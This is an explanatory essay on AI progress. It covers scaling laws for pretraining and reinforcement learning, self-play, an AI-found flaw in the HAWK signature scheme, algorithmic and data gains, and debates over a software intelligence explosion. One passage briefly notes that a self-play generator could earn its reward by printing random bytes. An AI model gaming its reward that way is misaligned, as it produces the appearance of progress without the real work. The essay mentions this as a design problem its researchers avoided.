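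In the other example, only one of N possible actions earns a reward, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. With a million actions, the agent may have to fail 999,999 times before it finds the right one. A faster computer shortens the thinking between attempts, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

Computing power can reduce the amount of data an agent needs. Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions quickly approach the true probabilities, because AIXI gets as much as possible out of each observation. An AI might also collect its own data by reading the internet or running experiments, so data needn't be scarce. But the information still has to come from the world, and an experiment can take as long as the process it measures.

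The goal is a separate input too. If a programmer reversed the rewards in chess, AIXI would use the same intelligence to lose. More calculation helps AIXI find better ways to earn a reward, but doesn't determine what earns one. Animals got their goals from natural selection rather than a programmer, and selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. Even instrumental goals, such as getting more compute, presuppose a reward to pursue.

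### Can an AI make its own data?

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go without any human games. According to Open Philanthropy, it trained on about 5 million games against itself. This works because the rules of Go describe the game completely, so every game a computer plays is a real game of Go, and the final position shows who has won. In a domain like this, developers can turn compute into data.

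Something similar works for language models in mathematics and programming. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets tasks and solves them, and training rewards it both for solving them and for setting tasks that are hard but learnable. The method uses no outside data, but it needs an environment to check the results, usually a program that runs the model's code. *SPELL* (2025), a paper on self-play for long documents, points out that this need limits the approach to domains where a program can verify the outcome. Such methods also usually start from a model that has already learned from human text.

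Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the human text as well. They started with two small, random networks. One, the generator, writes short computer programs. A computer runs them, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting their output. The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its prediction error fell steadily as they used more compute, along the curve

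L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is compute, E is a floor that the error approaches, and A and α are constants. The error fell at a rate comparable to that of models trained directly on such data. The learner had apparently picked up general patterns, such as copying and repetition, that appear in many kinds of data.

The experiment also compared self-play with a method close to AIXI's blind search, in which a fixed random process supplied the programs and favoured short ones, as AIXI's weights do. The learner improved much more slowly from these programs. In 164 million of them, the researchers found simple sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7 but no Fibonacci or geometric sequences. The self-play generator produced both by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Both versions had access to every possible program, so the difference came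 from how they searched.

The learner could not discover facts about our world this way. It might learn that a sequence tends to repeat itself, but not that Paris is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues treat these two kinds of information separately. In their model, self-play keeps adding general structure, but the missing facts raise the floor E, and no amount of self-play lowers it. The models they trained had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether the results hold for large ones. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, but not to train the models.

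Simulation has a similar limit. A flight simulator can give an AI endless practice because engineers know the physics of flight well enough to program it. A simulation of a new disease can't reveal how the disease spreads if nobody has measured that yet.

People still had to choose the goal in the self-play experiment. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They tried several alternatives and settled on a reward for output that builds on what the learner has recently learned.

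## How much capability does more compute buy today?

Language models trained on human text improve along the same kind of curve as the self-play models, so each equal improvement takes more compute than the one before.

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. The loss on each token of real text is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue.

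Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably as models get larger, and they advised companies to spend most of any extra compute on size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

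L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training data. A and B (406.4 and 410.7) set how large these errors are, and the exponents α and β (0.34 and 0.28) set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

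The two exponents are fairly close, so a company should increase model size and training data in about equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about four times the training data, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

### What ten times the compute does

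Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a company with ten times the compute can multiply both size and data by √10, or about 3.16. The size error then falls by 32%, because 3.16^0.34 is 1.48 and 1 ÷ 1.48 is 0.68. The data error falls by 28%. Together, the part of the loss that training can reduce falls by about 30%. Starting from Chinchilla, three such steps look like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size error | Data error | Total loss |
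| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.04, although the third adds 100 times as much compute as the first. Halving the reducible error takes about 100 times the compute. This is why AI companies have had to keep multiplying their spending to make steady progress. If a company added the same number of chips each year, its gains would soon become very small.

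The exact numbers are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the published estimates and their margins of error. The lower rows of the table also go far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit.

Developers still use scaling laws. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models that the company trains to check that a change still helps at larger scales before adopting it. But developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute, for which the Chinchilla results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies now go far past that ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Microsoft AI typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens for each parameter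 the model uses at a time.

### Why a small fall in error can bring a new skill

A small fall in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.86, can reflect important gains in capability, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict or depend on chance. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 90%, it has gained a useful skill, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

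Small improvements in per-step accuracy also make a large difference on long tasks. If any mistake means failure, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

OpenAI has published its own loss figures, but they are measured on a private set of text and so can't be compared with Chinchilla's. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could also make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 have brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began after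 an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which skills would appear at which loss. Scaling laws therefore let a company predict its next model's loss much better than the model's skills.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he also expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, usefulness could grow steadily even while the loss curve flattens. But nobody knows where the floor is, so this is hard to test.

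### More compute for reinforcement learning

Loss now explains much less of the difference between models than it used to. IT之家 reports figures that Kaplan published for three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but its score of 137 was below those of o1 and o3. The main reason is that o1 and o3 were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

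Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the first large study of them. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, R, on problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly different notation is:

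R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_half ÷ C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, C_half is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, a run has made 20% of its total gain at half of C_half, 50% at C_half, 80% at twice C_half and 94% at four times C_half. Doubling the compute therefore raises the pass rate a lot in the middle of the curve but very little near the top.

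The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Different training methods had different ceilings, and more compute could not make up for a low one. In one experiment, the researchers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Rounding had caused the programs that generated answers and the programs that trained the model to calculate slightly different probabilities, and the fix removed most of the mismatch. It mattered much less once the researchers had improved the rest of the method. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Starting with a larger model also helped. It passed the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

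Two companies describe steadier gains. Microsoft AI reports that its model's test scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern on training problems and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the S-shaped curve, whose middle part is nearly straight on that scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes as approximations to one learning process. It also finds that how well a fitted curve predicts later results depends on the training problems and the test. None of these studies found that each doubling of compute brings a larger gain than the last, which the popular argument requires.

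### Thinking for longer

A company can also leave the model as it is and spend more inference compute on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that do this, and Epoch AI has ECI scores for both the standard and Pro versions. The Pro version scored less than half a point higher for o3 and GPT-5, about 2 points higher for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points higher for GPT-5.5. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 3 points is between two and three months of progress. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the larger gains for newer models may be partly noise, but it makes sense that a stronger model would make better use of extra compute.

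Training also affects how much a model can do with each token. Meta penalised long reasoning when it trained Muse Spark. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. A company that counted only tokens would have missed the efficiency gain in the middle stage.

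Meta also compared one agent that thinks for longer with several that work in parallel and then combine their results. The parallel agents did better with about the same waiting time. They can use more chips at once, whereas a single agent must produce its tokens one after another.

### The Capabilities Index and the growth of compute

The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The ECI roughly indicates how much capability this growth added over part of that period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. The best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards.

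On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold increase. If compute had been the only cause, each tenfold increase would therefore have added about 9 points under the older trend and 20 under the newer one. The apparent doubling in 2024 came from companies finding a new way to use compute.

Grok 4, which still has the largest known training run, came out in July 2025 and scored 147. Epoch AI lists scores for seven Claude models that Anthropic released between February and July 2026, all between 152 and 162. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI also finds that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

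The ECI scale has no natural unit, so its straight-line trend doesn't mean that usefulness grows linearly. Small differences in score are also unreliable. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in September 2026 and 169 by November. But the trend is consistent with the scaling curves in that steady gains on standard tests have accompanied multiplicative increases in compute, improvements in methods and data, or all of these.

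### What $100,000 bought

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for proving who sent a message). This is an unusually clear example of what inference compute can do with a strong model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering HAWK as a standard that would be safe from quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

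Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several copies of Claude working together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. They read the published research, ran experiments and wrote a program to check the attack. The person in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

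HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but not whether such a symmetry could be found. Mythos found one. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps. An attacker using the old method would have needed 67 million times more computing power to recover a key as quickly. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before, and its designers withdrew it (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

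The amount of compute was small. At Denain and Wu's prices, $100,000 rents between 33,000 and 67,000 chip-hours. OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could supply that in under three minutes. The $100,000 doesn't include the cost of training Mythos.

### Could a weaker model have done it?

Anthropic doesn't report giving the HAWK problem to a weaker model, so the evidence is indirect. In principle, a weaker model could make up for its lower ability with more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

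1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average number of attempts needed is 1 ÷ p. Suppose each attempt by a weaker model costs $10,000. If p is one in 100, success costs about $1 million on average, which a government or a large company could easily pay. If p is one in a billion, it costs $10 trillion. "At any price" therefore has a trivial answer, since exhaustive search would eventually find the attack. What matters is how fast p falls as models get weaker.

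Models of similar strength probably have a reasonable chance of breaking HAWK. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). That twofold gap on the full-strength schemes is small enough that more attempts might close it. Anthropic notes that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A model from that time would very probably have failed on HAWK at any affordable budget.

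To measure how much repeated attempts help, Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try was correct. On a set of puzzles called BoxNet, one 14-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% with one try and 34% with 1,024. If the model had a one-in-1,000 chance of solving each puzzle on each try, it would have solved about 64% with 1,024 tries. So for many of the puzzles, its chance must have been far below one in 1,000, and another thousand tries would have added little.

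Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the result to 9.9% with one try and 51% with 1,024. After this training, the model could solve puzzles that it had previously failed to solve in a thousand attempts. But often, especially on mathematics tests, the trained model did better than before with one try and worse with 1,024. It had become more reliable but less varied, and extra attempts help most when they differ from each other. In a sample of 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

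The HAWK project shows how copies can help in this way. Two copies investigated the idea behind the attack. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

### When more copies stop helping

Companies will be able to run many more copies of their AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. But copies can only share work that divides into parts. If a tenth of a project has to be done one step at a time, even unlimited copies can finish it at most ten times faster than one copy could.

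Someone also has to recognise a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues could count a puzzle as solved after one success in 1,024 tries because they had a way to check every answer. Without a check, a common method is to have the copies vote, but this can fail however many copies there are. If each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

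A program could test the HAWK attack by running it, but Anthropic's second project had no such test. Mythos worked on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and at first kept stopping because it had concluded that the problem was impossible. After a researcher sent it a few messages insisting on new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best known one. The attack would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, far too many for anyone to test it by running it. Mythos developed it in a week, at a similar cost of about $100,000, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. With a hundred times the compute, Anthropic might have had a hundred such attacks for the same two researchers to check.

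## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and data instead?

Researchers measure software's contribution as the yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency, which includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's best guess, in a 2026 review, is that efficiency rises about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If both figures are right, multiplying them gives 50-fold annual growth in effective compute, and software accounts for 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Software's share would be 30% if efficiency doubled each year and 71% if it rose 50-fold.

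### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to estimate progress from better algorithms and data is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and fit a line to show how quickly the training compute they needed fell over time. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so one unusual pair of models can ruin the estimate. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. Analysts can throw out a result like that, but smaller distortions are harder to spot.

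The other method fits one statistical model to many AI models, relating their capability to their compute and release date. This makes better use of the data but depends more on assumptions. One such model assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. But companies with better software often have more compute too, so its estimates can mix up the two effects. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, argued that the model's estimate of efficiency growth could be too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of that estimate.

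Both methods mostly miss reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. They also rely on benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. The pretraining estimates that Epoch AI collected have central values from 3 to 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300, so its figure of 10 is a judgement based on widely varying results.

GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Epoch AI used the scores of older GPT models to estimate how much more compute it would have taken to match the newer model with GPT-3's methods. It found that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year, which compounds to between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years. This is only a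 rough check, because it compares one pair of models on one exam, and developers had known about the exam for most of those five years.

### Retraining models with old methods

A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' design has changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Yet both are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and they work in broadly similar ways.

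Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by swapping individual components of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older versions. They measured how much more training compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range made training 1.9 times more efficient, and a newer way of representing word order made it 1.4 times more efficient. Several other changes had smaller effects.

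Multiplying the separate gains from four newer components suggested that together they would make the model 3.4 times more efficient, but when the researchers replaced all four at once, the difference was only 1.3 times. They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T Ford into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Measuring each improvement separately and multiplying the results will therefore overestimate the total gain.

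The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. For both designs, loss fell along the same kind of curve as in the self-play experiment, L = E + A × C^(−α). The exponent α, which sets how quickly loss falls with compute, was about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore grow by 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24-fold, to keep up, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

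Extending these lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and adding other improvements, gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Does the gain grow with compute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTM to early transformer | 846 | Yes |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data instead of Kaplan's | Almost 10 | Yes, at large scales |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the model works on each token) | 2 | Assumed not to |
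| Later refinements to the transformer | About 1.3 | Hardly |
| All together | 21,400 | |

The researchers calculated the Chinchilla gain from the published scaling formula, and took the figure for mixture of experts from other studies.

The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table assumes the trend continues over another millionfold increase in compute. In a revised version of the paper, the total gain at 2023's level of compute is 3,360 times, about half the original estimate. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move that figure as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The researchers also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. However, they directly measured the gap growing between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, and in every version of the calculation the two changes whose benefits grow with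 scale account for most of the progress.

### When better software needs more compute

Some algorithmic improvements, such as the transformer, help more as compute grows, which makes it hard to say how much progress comes from software. If researchers had adopted the transformer in 2018, then invented nothing else until 2025 and only added compute, the usual measure would still show steady algorithmic progress, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing (Byrnes 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

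Gundlach and colleagues took one modern design and increased its compute at the historical rate. Its efficiency rose by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but did not rise at all when measured against a standard transformer. Both results are correct, because the LSTM comparison shows what the world gained from the transformer, while the transformer comparison shows whether researchers found anything new.

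No formula can fairly divide a gain between compute and software when it depends on both, as a rectangle's area depends on both its width and its height. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without large amounts of compute, and the same compute would have achieved far less without the transformer.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the original results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to estimate how much of the gain would have remained if compute had stopped growing. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain still comes from the switch to transformers.

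The real effect of scale may be larger than this. Forethought cites two later studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts also grew with compute, reaching 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards. But nobody has yet measured how that benefit changes with compute.

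More compute can also make good ideas easier to find. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly have beaten the best LSTM at the amounts of compute now available. At small scales, researchers could have mistaken the difference for better tuning. This supports part of the popular view, because companies that bought more chips got more out of their methods and could see more easily which ones worked, though they still needed methods that could use the chips.

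Some claims of rapid software progress may count hardware gains twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put software progress at about 4 times a year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work that only keeps a growing number of chips busy. If a company buys more chips, their utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. That recovery makes training 1.5 times faster, but an estimate of hardware growth that assumes the new chips run at 60% utilisation already includes the gain.

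### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the contribution of better data. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far more capable. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Qwen3's also included huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions that AI models had written to teach the skills people test. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

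AI companies also spend heavily on data. Millidge put the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Much of their work is paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Developers also build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on.

Millidge based the argument mainly on experience, and the Qwen3 example is not a clean comparison because Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more compute. As a better test, Millidge suggested training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

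The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague later ran an experiment of this kind, described in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected a public training recipe and a public set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, whose developers published its full training method. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest from pages that developers had used a program to select as most likely to improve a model. The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on different sets of text isn't comparable.

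At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times more efficient (51% a year), and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient (24% a year). Together, they made it only about 15 times more efficient (57% a year). Multiplying the two separate gains would have given 44 times, so these improvements overlap too.

This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. All the recipes were transformers, so the experiment left out the largest algorithmic improvement. It also measured test scores, which depend heavily on whether the training text teaches the right things. In an online discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one of Gundlach's co-authors stressed that their measure was based on loss and could not explain improvements in capability generally.

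Better filtering may also help large models less than small ones, because large models can tolerate more low-quality text and because a company that discards too much text has to train repeatedly on the rest. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, text written by AI, and new material from human experts. These omissions probably explain some of the difference between its 57% a year and Epoch AI's tenfold, but the size of the difference is also a reason to treat the tenfold figure with caution.

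Byrnes makes a similar estimate from real training costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open-source project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a saving of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that the saving could consist of:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

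The individual numbers are guesses, but they show that a large fall in cost doesn't require a large improvement in any one thing.

### Learning from a stronger model

AI companies can also use a strong model to produce training data for a weaker one, a method called distillation. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

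By the usual measure, this is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but that measure counts only the compute used to train the small model. If BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took 3, producing DistilBERT from scratch took 103. The small model still takes less compute to run, and anyone with access to a strong model can make a weaker one with little compute.

Distillation therefore helps followers more than leaders. A company building the most capable model has no better model to copy, although it can run its own model for longer on each problem and train the next one on the best answers. Epoch AI suggests that distillation may have helped the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute.

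AI-generated data is partly a product of earlier compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. A model trained on this data will look efficient because its developer did some of the computation in advance.

### Could data run short?

If better data has driven much of the progress, a shortage of data could slow it down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, describes three kinds of shortage. A company may lack quantity, meaning it needs more of the kinds of examples it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It may lack quality, such as when it has students' solutions to problems but needs experts' solutions. Or it may lack coverage, meaning its data has no examples of some skills, such as operating factory machines.

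Davidson asks whether any of these would stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research and rapidly improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the quantity of data matters least, because forecasts of an explosion extend the past trend of needing less compute and data for the same capability, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

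Data quality is a harder problem. So far, developers have improved data by moving it closer to the best that people can do. They filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations, and ask AI to rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, there will be no better examples to collect, so AI will have to make them by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson expects this to work, but more slowly.

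Coverage in training data becomes a problem when AI invents new methods. Today's models work well with the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A method that an AI discovered last week would have no such literature. AI could match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on its own inventions until it produced enough practice material. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

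Davidson argues that both problems would slow each round of improvement by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose the first step beyond human level would otherwise take four months and the next one month. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

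### Does the slowdown stay the same?

This argument depends on the penalty staying about the same from one step to the next. In Davidson's example, if data problems made the first step take 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. To prevent acceleration, the penalty on the second step would therefore have to be at least four times the penalty on the first.

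It might grow that much in fields where answers are hard to check. As AI moves further beyond human ability, people will find it harder to judge whether the training examples are right, and errors could pass into the next model. Mathematics and programming have automatic checks, but choosing a promising research direction does not. Davidson also considers whether progress might speed up once AI has passed the human level. This could happen if data has already been getting harder to improve as it approaches that level, because past trends would then include that difficulty. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely. There is no direct evidence for any of these patterns, because no company has yet had to improve its data in every area without human examples.

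Davidson notes that today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes. He expects an explosion to produce a learning algorithm as efficient as the human one, but a reader of his Forethought newsletter objected that the explosion might need such an algorithm before it could start. Researchers develop good judgement about which ideas to pursue from a small number of results, and must keep updating it as the field changes. An AI that learns slowly from new results might do well for a while and then get stuck.

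The record so far partly supports this objection. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. Davidson also says it is unclear how much this ability has improved. If Patel is right, much of the trend that forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate comes from using up a stock of human knowledge, and it may not continue. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that testing which data works best is the kind of trial and error that AI researchers could automate. They would still need compute to run the experiments.

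A shortage of data could also delay when AI takes over the research. Transformer quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argues that an AI needs data to master developing new models. Davidson largely accepts this. AI companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If skills from reinforcement learning don't transfer well to new tasks, companies may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

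According to a more optimistic reply in the discussion of Millidge's essay, companies can keep finding skills their models lack, building data for those skills and adding it to the next training run. AI can help with each step. This process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if AI never learns as efficiently as people do.

Another dispute is about skills outside computing. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* recounts Patel asking how an AI could match a diplomat like Henry Kissinger or a founder like Steve Jobs without relevant real-world data. Davidson answers that an AI with an efficient learning algorithm would not need much. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience in each to learn from.

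But those recordings would contain no example of anything that takes longer than four months. An AI could watch thousands of sales calls and still not see whether a five-year business plan succeeded. Recording more people wouldn't fix this, although old records might help. Davidson also expects some companies to refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. He still thinks AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. This seems more plausible for jobs with quick feedback than for diplomacy.

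Davidson considers the dependence of some algorithmic improvements on scale a more serious obstacle than any of the data shortages. He suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this alone could plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

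## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it fizzle out?

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Progress speeds up if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists have a standard equation for this, which replaces Yudkowsky's k with quantities people can try to measure.

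### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research going on. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth in efficiency. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same amount of research brings half as much growth once efficiency has doubled.

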